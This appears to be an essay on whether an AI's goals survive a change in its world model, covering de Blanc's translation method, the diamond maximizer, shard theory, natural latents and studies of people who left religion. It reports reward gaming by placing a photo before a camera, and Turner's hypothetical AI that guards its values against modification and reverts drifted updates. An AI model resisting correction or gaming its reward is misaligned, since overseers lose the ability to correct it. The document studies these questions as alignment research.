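# Do learned values survive a change of world model? The argument from human values to AI

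## How a change of world model can break a goal

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal stops being well defined because the agent has changed its picture of the world. Peter de Blanc set out the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a short paper from the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He worried that an AI might pursue a goal stated in terms that its later science discards. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner replied that physicists who learn quantum mechanics still care about their friends, so at least some minds keep their values through such a change. Whether that answer helps with AI depends on what goes wrong when a goal breaks.

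An agent's world model is the part of it that represents and predicts its surroundings. Its ontology is the set of things and states from which it builds that model, such as atoms, chess positions or rooms in a house. An ontological shift is a change in that set. A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can.

De Blanc's first example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmer can write the goal as a function of moving atoms. Then the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects, and its new model may not refer to them at all. The utility function would then lack the moving atoms it takes as input.

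A programmer who writes a utility function by hand has to understand the ontology it refers to. This is easy if the programmer designed the ontology, but may be impossible if the agent learned it. However, an agent that could never replace its programmer's ontology would not be very powerful. So de Blanc considers an agent that starts with an ontology people understand and then replaces it.

Stating the goal in terms of what the agent perceives avoids this difficulty, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised, uncomputable agent, works this way. It weighs all computable hypotheses about its inputs and maximises a reward that is one of those inputs. The drawback is that the agent then cares about its inputs rather than what causes them. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*,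 imagines an agent that receives reward when smiling faces appear on its video feed, and expects a capable one to put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, but these still assign numbers to histories of actions and percepts. A new theory of physics therefore cannot make them undefined, though they are not directly about anything outside the agent.

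### Translating the old goal

De Blanc wanted the goal to stay about the world, so he looked for a way to translate it. He worked with finite state models, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state given the previous one. A single matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

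Suppose U is the old utility function. The agent needs a utility for every *new* state, so it needs a map φ from new states to old ones. The translated goal is then U∘φ, which gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. Because φ is stochastic, it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution.

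De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled, and to be close to a one-to-one match when the models are nearly the same. He adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ. He then requires that each model be able to simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back, the result should agree with the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings once φ or φ⁻¹ has translated the states.

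The maps will usually fall short of this, and de Blanc measures the shortfall by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when the two are identical. Writing D for this divergence summed over the columns of a matrix, the best pair of maps makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

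The two sums are over the agent's possible actions. (De Blanc's displayed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms. Those products treat sensor readings as if they were states, and his text describes the version above.)

He tried this out on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, a step against an end wall leaves it where it is, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is (0, 0, 0, 1). Now it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple hill-climbing search from random starting points found several local optima, and the best φ from ten runs was this:

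| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated goal is the bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should stand at the new right end, as most people would expect. But this example is easy because the right end has a unique sensor reading, so any map that preserves the sensor predictions must match the new right end with the old one.

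The same matrix also translates goals that De Blanc did not try. Suppose the goal is to stand in the third cell, so that U is (0, 0, 1, 0). Then U∘φ is the third row of the table, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), and a maximiser would head for cell 4. In the old corridor, the third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, cell 3 is two steps from the left end and cell 4 is one step from the right end. A programmer who had counted from the left wanted cell 3, which has only about half the utility of cell 4 under the translated goal. The old utility function doesn't specify which way the programmer counted, because both ways led to the same cell until the corridor grew, so the old goal no longer clearly determines where to stand.

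Translating between the two models works well at the ends of the corridor but poorly in the middle, where all the cells look alike to the agent. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but in his figures the round trip from the new model returns the middle cell to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and puts it in each neighbouring cell with a probability of about 0.36.

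Even with a better search, U∘φ must give equal value to any two new states that φ translates alike, because the value it gives a new state depends only on that state's old counterparts. The agent therefore cannot come to care about a distinction that its old ontology could not draw. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and offered it as a starting point. It covers only finite models with unchanged sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large ontologies.

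### The diamond problem

MIRI's later work mostly used a different example, the task of writing a program that, with unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Soares scores such an agent by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the reference site Arbital, explains that the goal is deliberately simple because, if even this is hard, the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal cannot lie only in the complexity of human values.

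Finding the diamonds inside the agent's model of the world, a task that Soares calls ontology identification, is hard. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles. People may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since there may be something beneath quarks. Even if they do know, they may not know how the agent's model represents it. Arbital argues that the second obstacle is likely to come up first, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which is already an ontological shift, long before it finds new physics.

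AIXI is an extreme case of the second obstacle. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict its inputs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. A program that accurately predicts a webcam feed may contain a detailed simulation of atoms, but there is no general rule for finding that simulation in the program's working memory. Rewarding the agent for seeing diamonds does not help either, because a photograph in front of the camera would again earn the reward.

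Turner imagined a variant of AIXI that has such a rule. Its utility function scans the fifty most probable hypotheses, looks in the working memory of each for atomic representations of diamond, and counts what it finds. This works while the agent believes in atoms. But suppose its observations lead it to strongly favour physical theories that are not built on atoms. The scan then finds no diamond in any of the top fifty hypotheses, so every plan scores zero and the agent has no reason left to make diamond. The agent has made no mistake by its own standards, since it has updated on the evidence and still picks an action with the highest available score. The goal fails even though Turner gives the agent a scanner that nobody knows how to write.

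### Undefined, indifferent or mistranslated

The goals in these examples break in different ways. The temperature-holding agent's utility function is undefined for the new states. Turner's diamond-seeker has a well-defined utility function, but it gives every plan the same score, so the agent is indifferent between them. The corridor agent that was aiming for the third cell has a goal that is defined and distinguishes between plans, but that goal may have been translated into something its programmer never intended.

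The behaviour of an agent with an undefined goal depends on its program. A simple agent would halt with an error. In a larger one, a component with a narrow job, such as managing memory, might keep optimising for that job with nothing above it to constrain it, so it would be risky to assume that the agent would simply shut down. An agent that is indifferent between all plans looks safer. It would choose by its tie-breaking rule, and if that rule picks actions at random, they are unlikely to add up to a sustained plan against anyone.

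But exact indifference is easily broken. An agent of this kind compares two plans by taking the difference in their utility under each hypothesis, multiplying it by the probability of that hypothesis, and adding up the results. Hypotheses in which the plans tie contribute nothing. So if the plans differ in just one remaining hypothesis, where diamonds made of old-fashioned atoms exist, that hypothesis settles the choice, even if its probability is one in a trillion. Turner's agent is indifferent only because its utility function covers just the first fifty hypotheses. Without that cut-off, it would probably start to act again, for the sake of a world it considers almost certainly unreal.

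Mistranslation is the dangerous failure because the agent can still predict, plan and pursue a goal, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. The entry *ontological crisis* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, says that people might detect and repair some changes in an AI's preferences, but that others could go unnoticed until they cause harm. People would probably notice a goal that had become bizarre, but one that is nearly right may produce the same behaviour as the intended goal for a long time. In the corridor, an agent that starts at the left end takes the same first two steps whether it is heading for cell 3 or cell 4.

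Even deciding what counts as a correct translation can require a value judgement. An agent that wants carbon and then discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for its purposes. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The *Diamond maximizer* article settles the question by defining a carbon atom as having six protons and any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that definition.

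### An agent that never changes its ontology

One objection is that this kind of crisis could not happen to the agents people usually have in mind. Suppose the designers define the agent's prior (its initial probabilities for how the world might be) and its utility function over the same ontology. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is then about the things and states in that ontology, so it can never abandon them. If the evidence fits badly, the agent either grows more and more confused or builds a contorted explanation in the same terms, and in both cases its utility function still applies. De Blanc's agent gets into trouble only because he assumes that it replaces one ontology with another.

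This seems right about such agents, and it removes the problem of an undefined goal, but the agent may still fail to make the diamonds its designers wanted. Arbital's article describes AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical, pre-nuclear atoms and has the goal of making as many diamonds in them as possible. If it were placed in the real universe and shown the results of quantum experiments, it could not conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with electrons around them. The simplest explanation open to it is that it lives in a world of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. So AIXI-atomic would try to increase the amount of diamond in the world *outside* the simulation. It is unclear what it would actually do. Its goal has stayed fixed and well defined throughout, but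 pursuing it no longer means making the diamonds its designers had in mind.

The remaining problem is keeping a goal attached to the right things in the world, whether or not the agent officially changes its ontology. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and offers no candidate formula for it. Soares also regarded de Blanc's treatment as preliminary and the question as open.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes some progress on when translation is possible at all. It considers two models that make the same predictions about two observables but explain the connection between them with different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variable must account for the whole connection, so that once its value is known, neither observable gives any further information about the other. The paper proves that the first model's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's,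 whatever the second is, exactly when the first can also be worked out from either observable alone. An approximate version also holds. One of the paper's examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be worked out from any one chunk of the gas, and given which the detailed states of well-separated chunks are independent.

The theorem makes de Blanc's opening example look less troubling. A quantum model that makes the same predictions about the chunks, and accounts for what they have in common, must contain the temperature in some form. An agent whose goal was about temperature itself, rather than the motion of atoms, would have something in the new model to transfer its goal to. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will transfer it, and many goals concern things that meet neither condition as neatly.

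It does suggest stating goals at a higher level than physics, and people may already do something similar. De Blanc ended by urging researchers to find out how humans reinterpret their values. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, offers a partial answer. It places everything humans value in high-level models, such as those that contain tables and chairs, which is why those values can survive a radical change in what people believe about atoms and quarks. A footnote leaves open what happens to values if the high-level models themselves change.

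## The argument from human values and the mechanism behind it

People often learn that the world is made of something other than they had thought, and they seem to keep caring about the same things. Besides the physicists who still care about their friends, Turner gives the example of children, who don't stop caring about animals when they learn that animals are made of cells. He contrasts both with his diamond-seeking variant of AIXI. The human genome and the definition of AIXI each specify a kind of intelligent agent, but only the kind specified by the genome seems to handle ontological shifts well.

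Turner calls this a general alignment property, meaning a feature that would interest almost anyone trying to align an agent, whatever they wanted it to value. One example is the ability to care about things in the world, such as dogs, rather than about one's own observations. Another is the ability to keep caring about those things under a new theory of what they are. A particular AI's valuing chairs would not count as a general alignment property.

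Eleven years after De Blanc asked for a study of how people reinterpret their values, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) began something like it in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. The opening post, which Turner and Pope published in July 2022, argues that if a mind has some property, there is a true causal explanation of how it came to have that property, even if nobody knows the explanation yet. Some people care about diamonds, so a genome and an upbringing can together produce a mind that does. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that some version of AIXI could care about diamonds. Turner and Pope imagine an alien announcing that its species has built computers out of protein, which stand for people, and given them human values. Alignment researchers would want to know how the aliens had done it, even if they doubted that the method would work for smarter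 machines.

This is mainly an argument for studying how people form values. Turner expressly rejected the inference that because alignment "works well" for dogs and people, it will probably work for slightly superhuman AI. He wanted to know which reward circuits had to fire, how often, and what concepts a person already needed for values to form. He also accepted that human value formation might turn out to be too messy to learn from, though he thought the evidence for this was surprisingly weak. One reader objected that nobody values diamonds, as chemists define them, for their own sake. That may be true, but the argument only requires that people value something outside their own heads, such as friends or dogs.

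### The argument in steps

The argument about ontological shifts is scattered over several posts and comments. Put together, it goes like this:

1. People keep their values through ontological shifts.
2. The way people learn within a lifetime explains this, and they have no special evolved device for it.
3. The training of AI systems shares the relevant features of human learning.
4. So the learned values of an AI can survive an ontological shift too.

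People are an example only if the physicist and the child really changed their ontology, rather than adding facts to the one they had, and still value the same things afterwards. Even then, the argument shows only that an AI's values *can* survive such a change, not that they will or that they were the right values to begin with.

Turner's case against a special device starts with a problem in AI design. Designers who want an AI to value trees cannot write, before training, a program that will find the concept of a tree inside the trained network, because they don't know where or in what form the network will store it. The genome has the same problem if, as Turner believes, the cortex starts out more or less random and people learn their concepts. It can wire a simple detector for cute faces to the retina, because the retina's layout is predictable, but it cannot specify a circuit that detects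 when a child has just learned about cells and then repairs the child's values.

Learned concepts may reliably end up in the same part of the brain, where evolution could have wired circuits to them. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop a very different arrangement of brain areas, so a circuit that responded to activity in the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them. In 2022 he put the chance that the genome has access to several mental events of this kind at 3% to 8%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a training method that can confine chosen kinds of learning to chosen parts of a network. If a training method can do that, the genome might be able to as well.

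Even if Turner's original view was right, the genome still sets the brain's architecture, reward circuits and learning settings, and some of these may be what makes human values robust. So the absence of a dedicated mechanism does not show that any learner's values would be equally robust, and it matters a lot which of these features an AI would need to share.

One reader suggested a much simpler answer. People value sweet things because they have a sweetness detector connected to reward, and the detector stays the same when they learn what sugar is. The reader asked why AIXI couldn't be given a diamond detector in the same way. Turner answered that AIXI has nothing like the human process that turns reward into learned values, so its "reward" is just a utility function over its observations. The detector theory seems to explain sweetness, but it has more trouble with friends, since nobody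 is born with a detector for them. It also doesn't solve the problem of the photograph in front of the camera.

Pope told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI alignment, that he sees a "startling degree of convergence" between the brain and modern AI. The brain learns mostly by predicting what its senses will receive, and a language model learns mostly by predicting text. In both, a smaller amount of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) then directs the resulting abilities.

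Pope also thinks that the best way to give an AI human-like values is to copy, as far as possible, the process that produces them in people. He compares this to copying a painting by having a second painter paint it again instead of photographing it. A photograph gets the colours almost exactly right but has none of the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. The second painter will match the colours less well but will reproduce some of these other properties, even if nobody thought to ask for them. This is a reason to imitate human learning when we don't know what matters about its results. To judge whether AI training already imitates it closely enough, we need some idea of which part of human learning keeps values intact.

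### How a shard forms

In Turner and Pope's theory, a person's values consist of shards, which are learned influences on decisions that past reward has strengthened and that are active in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, which triggers credit assignment. This process strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations. The result is a "friendship shard".

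A shard affects choices through the person's world model. An active juice shard makes a child more likely to adopt plans that the child predicts will lead to juice. Turner and Pope call this bidding for a plan. Which shards are active depends on the situation, so somebody might want pretzels when a bag of them is nearby and hardly think of them otherwise.

Pope told AXRP that values also affect which plans come to mind. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her to safety, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, even though the explosion would also get her out.

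The person's ordinary concept of the friend can activate a friendship shard, so the value doesn't require a function that takes a complete state of the world as its input. After a course in quantum mechanics, the physicist still has this concept and still uses it to recognise a face across the street, so the value doesn't become undefined as the temperature-holding agent's goal did. But this only explains why the value survives in situations that the physicist still describes in the old way, not whether the physicist would care about the friend under the new description.

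### Many ontologies at once

Pope addressed this in reply to a reader. He thinks that a learner always has something more like a continuous range of ontologies than a single one, and uses different ones in different situations. The learner therefore practices carrying its values between ontologies long before it hears about cells. A small child, for instance, may know her grandmother first as a face and a smell, then also as a voice on the telephone, a name on a birthday card, and a person who gets tired and has opinions. If the child has pleasant experiences of her grandmother under all these descriptions, credit assignment can tie her affection to each of them. When a teacher later explains that her grandmother is made of cells, the child gains one more description of someone she already knows in several ways.

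Pope does not think that evolution did anything special to bring this about. He expects the same robustness in many kinds of learning system, which the argument needs if it is to apply to AI. He offered no experiment, but his account could be tested by comparing an agent that learned its goal under many different descriptions with an agent that learned it under only one. The first agent should cope better with a new description.

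He also made a separate point, that people hardly ever model one another as heaps of cells or quantum fields because doing so is rarely useful. The reader largely agreed, and described an ontological shift in people as the arrival of extra concepts that overlap with the old ones and give them no reason to change. This may well be true, but it differs from the explanation that values survive because people have practice transferring them to new ontologies. With that practice, values might also survive the loss of the old ontology. But if they survive because people still use the old ontology every day, the physicist's friendship has never had to be transferred, and it is weak evidence about an agent that does discard its old concepts.

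### Training an AI to value diamonds

Turner later described how this might work in an AI, using MIRI's example of diamonds. He calls his account a story with invented details, and thinks that it shows the kind of training that could succeed. He does not claim that it would. The AI only has to care about diamonds and go on caring about them as it becomes more intelligent. (It also kills everyone, which Turner allows because human welfare is not the goal in this exercise.)

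In Turner's story, a large network first learns to predict images, text and other data that feature diamonds more often than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner hopes that by this point the network has a concept of diamond much like ours. He is relying on diamond being a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured.

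Next, the trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a group of five chairs, or a shiny white object that is not a diamond. The diamond concept is one of the few things in the network that separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so training should produce something like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it". Turner wants this to happen early, before the robot knows enough about its training to behave well just to avoid being changed.

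The trainers never have to define a diamond. The agent steers towards typical diamonds because its concept responds most strongly to them. This avoids the question about carbon-14 that arose for the hand-written goal, at least in ordinary cases. In unusual cases, what counts as a diamond depends on the concept the agent happened to learn.

The agent then works through mazes, chess games and other tasks, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each. Meanwhile it keeps learning by prediction, so its world model grows and may come to include concepts that no human has. Turner thinks these would not replace the old concept of diamond, which he says has "job security". The old concept already guides the agent to its reward, so each reward strengthens it further and leaves little for a rival concept to improve.

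This is the story's most direct answer to the problem of ontological shift, since the old concept survives by staying in use. The protection seems to last only while the agent keeps receiving rewards and the old concept is good enough for earning them. If a new way of representing diamonds let the agent find many more of them, the same process could favour the new representation.

Turner expects the agent to take over the job of preserving its values once it can reason about its own training. It will see that a future version that cares less about diamonds would make fewer of them, so it will try to prevent that change. It could test each update on an isolated copy of itself and go back to an earlier version if its values had drifted. It would have some advantages over human researchers because it could read and edit its own network. In Turner's story, the agent's shards eventually settle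 their conflicts and merge into one utility function that applies in all situations. Soares has disputed this story. A utility function is also the sort of goal that broke in de Blanc's example. If the agent discovers new physics after its shards merge, whether it still values diamonds will depend on how well it can translate the goal, because the trainers will no longer be there to reward the right concept.

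One of the open questions Turner lists is about an ontological shift. Suppose the AI believes that it is a robot, and then discovers that it is a program running across many machines in a server farm. Would its desire to be near diamonds still become active in the right situations?

In training, a diamond near the robot's camera was also near the thing that the AI took itself to be. After the discovery, a diamond can be near one but not the other, just as counting from the left and counting from the right gave different results once the corridor had a fifth cell. The AI might keep sending robots to diamonds, have diamonds brought to the servers, or lose interest in being near them. Its concept of diamond could stay intact throughout, since the change is in its concept of itself. Turner expects more thinking to settle the question. If Pope is right about practice, training the AI in many different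 bodies might help, because "near me" would already have had several meanings.

### When an old concept can be recovered

For the diamond story to work, the old concept has to persist, or the agent has to be able to reconstruct it from its new ones. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about reconstruction. Their two models belong to two agents, Alice and Bob, but we can also think of Alice as an agent before a discovery and Bob as the same agent after it. Write X₁ and X₂ for the two observables, and Λᴬ and Λᴮ for Alice's and Bob's hidden variables. The conditions are then:

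- **Agreement:** P(X₁, X₂) is the same in both models.
- **Mediation:** in each model, Λ accounts for the whole connection, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The colour of a bicycle's frame in a photograph satisfies redundancy, because any small patch of the frame reveals it. Alice's variable Λᴬ must then be a function of Bob's variable Λᴮ. Anything you can work out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's variable has to account for all the information they share, so it must contain Alice's.

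The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. He can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice wants her variable to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts will rarely fit exactly, so the size of the errors matters. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flip it 1,000 times, and note whether heads or tails came up more often. They then repeat this with the same coin. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about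 that result.

There is also some reason to expect agents to keep using natural latents, rather than merely being able to reconstruct them. A natural latent contains just the information that its observables share, so a system that has to predict one part of the world from another, and has limited room to carry information between them, should tend to represent it. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition and do not prove it. If it is right, an agent may keep using Turner's concept of diamond even without reward, provided that the concept is a natural latent.

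Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. In a weaker, "stochastic" kind, neither observable has to determine the hidden variable, but each must give as much information about it as both do together. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, even approximately, one of the stricter kind exists too. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question remains open.

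The agreement condition is a bigger difficulty for ontological shifts, because a real discovery usually changes what people predict. A chemist who believes that water is an element and one who knows that it is H₂O expect different results when an electric current passes through it. We would like to say they share a concept of water, but the theorem does not apply to observations on which they disagree.

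The discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper also showed that their theorem is not guaranteed to hold when predictions agree only approximately. Two probability distributions can be very close by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that de Blanc used, and still have very different natural latents. One participant in a related discussion doubted that agents with slightly different training data would differ in this way. Another version of the theory, which uses program lengths instead of probabilities, partly avoids the problem.

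The two models also need to agree on only some predictions. For example, both chemists make the same predictions about how two cups of water from the same jug will freeze and boil. If the old concept of water is a natural latent over those observations, and the new theory fully accounts for the connection between the observations, the new theory must contain the old concept in some form. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to outlast their theories. The guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly.

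That may be enough for water, but as a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's paper points out, people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings do not come close to determining. A friend may be unhappy and hide it so well that you could not tell from either Monday's conversation or Friday's. The unhappiness then fails the redundancy condition for those two conversations, so the theorem does not guarantee that a new model which explains them both will represent it.

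## Have human values really been through such a change?

Ten years before Turner and Pope used the physicist as an example, the cryptographer Wei Dai drew nearly the opposite lesson from how people cope with physics. In 2012 he imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects that obey roughly high-school physics, plus people and pets with a rudimentary psychology. Its utility function takes those objects and their properties as input. Then a prankster replaces the world model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours but now receives only particles, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

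Dai thought that human values have much the same form. Our everyday model sorts the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter", and treats all three as basic. It represents someone's pain as a label attached to that person. It also makes selfishness easy, since one only has to treat the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else. An AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

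In Dai's view, people don't crash when they study physics because they never make the prankster's change. They keep their everyday ontology and the values that refer to it, and add physics as a tool for special cases. Dai called this "rather clever", because it lets a physicist use quantum mechanics without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. But he doubted it would be enough in a future with vast numbers of copies of the same person, or minds that had merged into groups without clear boundaries. We could no longer use everyday labels to tell who is who, and would have to work out what our values imply about the underlying physics. He suspected there might be no good way to do this.

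Pope described almost the same fact when he said that people rarely model one another as cells. He sees this as part of how values survive, while Dai takes it to mean that people have put off the hard part.

The example of the physicist can't settle this, because both accounts predict that the physicist will go on caring about friends. A better test is a question the everyday model doesn't answer. In the discussion of Dai's post, one participant asked when a fetus becomes capable of feeling pain, and which animals can feel it. People who agree that pain is bad still disagree about this, partly over the facts and partly over what should count as pain, which is the question Dai thinks we normally avoid.

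Another reader replied that human values are already about the real world. Perception and thought turn the state of the world, w, into a person's mental map, m(w), and the person's values turn that map into a judgement, v(m(w)). So v∘m is a function of the world, whatever the world is made of. This seems right, but if an actor takes a friend's place and the person is fooled, v∘m rates that world as highly as one in which the friend is still there. To rule that out, we would have to define when a map is accurate, and we don't know what an accurate map of a copied mind would look like.

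### Made of something else, missing or split

Friends and dogs are easy cases. When we learn that a friend is made of atoms, there is no real doubt about which atoms, and anyone who was a friend before is still one afterwards.

Other discoveries show that something people valued does not exist. Someone whose aim in life is to please God may conclude that there is no God. Someone who thinks that people deserve blame because their choices have no prior causes may conclude that every choice has prior causes. Nothing in the new world model then matches what they valued.

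A valued thing can also split into several candidates. This happens when features that were always found together no longer are, and the old value doesn't determine which of them mattered. It happened to the third cell of de Blanc's corridor, and it would happen to personal identity if a machine could copy people. At present, only one person will have your memories tomorrow, and that person will also have your body. If a machine made an exact copy of you overnight, two people would have your memories, but only one would have your old body. If you wanted to avoid pain tomorrow, you would have to decide whose pain that included. Someone who believes in one vote per person would have to decide whether a thousand copies get a thousand votes.

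*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, describes a split that follows from known physics. Suppose a programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms gives an AI the rule that only people who exist now matter morally. In relativity, which distant events are happening "now" depends on how the observer is moving. If the observer's speed towards a place at distance d changes by v, the present there shifts by about vd/c², where c is the speed of light. The Earth's rotation carries someone at the equator at about 465 metres per second. This shifts the present by less than a ten-millionth of a second on the other side of the planet, but by almost four years in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. If people had settled there, some of them could move in and out of moral relevance every day as the Earth turned. The AI might choose a standard frame of reference, count only people whose births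 it could in principle have observed, or abandon the rule. The post leaves open which would be best.

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity implies that observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are happening now, yet people still care about "everyone alive today". They can ignore the problem because everyone alive is on the Earth or very near it, where the disagreements are negligible. So a value can look robust for more than a century merely because nobody has applied it to cases where the old and new ontologies conflict.

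Dai did not think that losing faith in God was a severe ontological crisis, if it was one at all. The believer's world model loses gods but keeps oneself, other people and matter. However, God may have had priority over everything else. As one reader pointed out, someone who always puts avoiding God's displeasure first will make almost every choice on that basis, because one option nearly always carries a slightly higher risk of displeasing God. After losing faith, that person has to make every choice based on concerns that had rarely decided one before.

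### Re-attaching a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues that if we discover that X consists of Y, we *should* by default feel about Y as we felt about X.

To illustrate this, Yudkowsky supposes that people value warmth in the outside world for its own sake, and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing moving particles doesn't feel warm, so people might despair and declare that there is no such thing as heat. He argues that this is really a value judgement that heat was only worth having if it was a basic part of the universe. The moving particles *are* the heat, and people can go on valuing it by making a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine the particles.

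Yudkowsky accepts that consistency alone doesn't require this. An agent that has erased all its feelings about warmth is consistent, and so is an agent that values the motion of particles. A confused person could become either, and Yudkowsky can only appeal to what seems more sensible to that person now. He also thinks people may be lucky that they can't rewrite their own minds, because someone half persuaded to give up on warmth still has the old feelings and may return to valuing it. If he is right, some of the stability in Turner's examples may come from people's inability to edit themselves.

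His default is less helpful when something people value turns out to be two different things. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing, then learned that they were different, they might go on valuing both, or they might come to feel differently about one of them.

Yudkowsky considers what to do when something we value turns out not to exist. His example is someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants, and then stops believing in God. This person could despair, or look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that. Yudkowsky would rather they go back to the moral feelings that came before the theory and attach those to the new picture of the world. Likewise, people who had valued heat as "caloric", a fluid that scientists once believed in, should go back to their feelings about warmth rather than start valuing electricity because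 it is the closest thing to a fluid.

But going back may discard something good. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped produce explicit opposition to slavery, and that babies aren't born believing that all sapient beings should have rights. Someone who kept only the feelings that came before any mistaken belief might lose the belief in those rights. Yudkowsky leaves open how far back to go, so two people who start with the same values could both follow his advice carefully and end up with different values.

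### People who lose their faith

Psychologists have studied people who leave a religion, though none of these studies was designed to test whether values survive an ontological shift. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren et al., 2021) compared people who were currently, formerly or never religious. Its first study surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom were formerly religious. On measures such as how helpful people considered themselves, the currently religious scored highest, the never religious lowest, and the formerly religious in between.

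In the second study, 1,626 people could give part of their payment to Save the Children. The formerly religious gave less than the currently religious but more than the never religious. Young (2020) points out in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* that the researchers had first asked everyone about religion, which may have made people with a religious past more generous. The third study used annual surveys of 31,604 New Zealanders. In any given year, volunteers who left religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

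Van Tongeren and three co-authors found the same pattern in people's support for moral principles such as care and loyalty, with the formerly religious between the religious and the never religious. For *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), they surveyed samples of 312 and 957 people, then used four waves of data on 2,071 adolescents and young adults. Two of the co-authors, Philip Schwadel and Sam Hardy, write in The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values* that the longer people have been out of religion, the more their values resemble those of people who were never religious. But the formerly religious aren't always in the middle. Gayman (2021) reports in *‘Residue effect’* that they were more likely than the never religious to value pleasure, achievement and directing their own lives.

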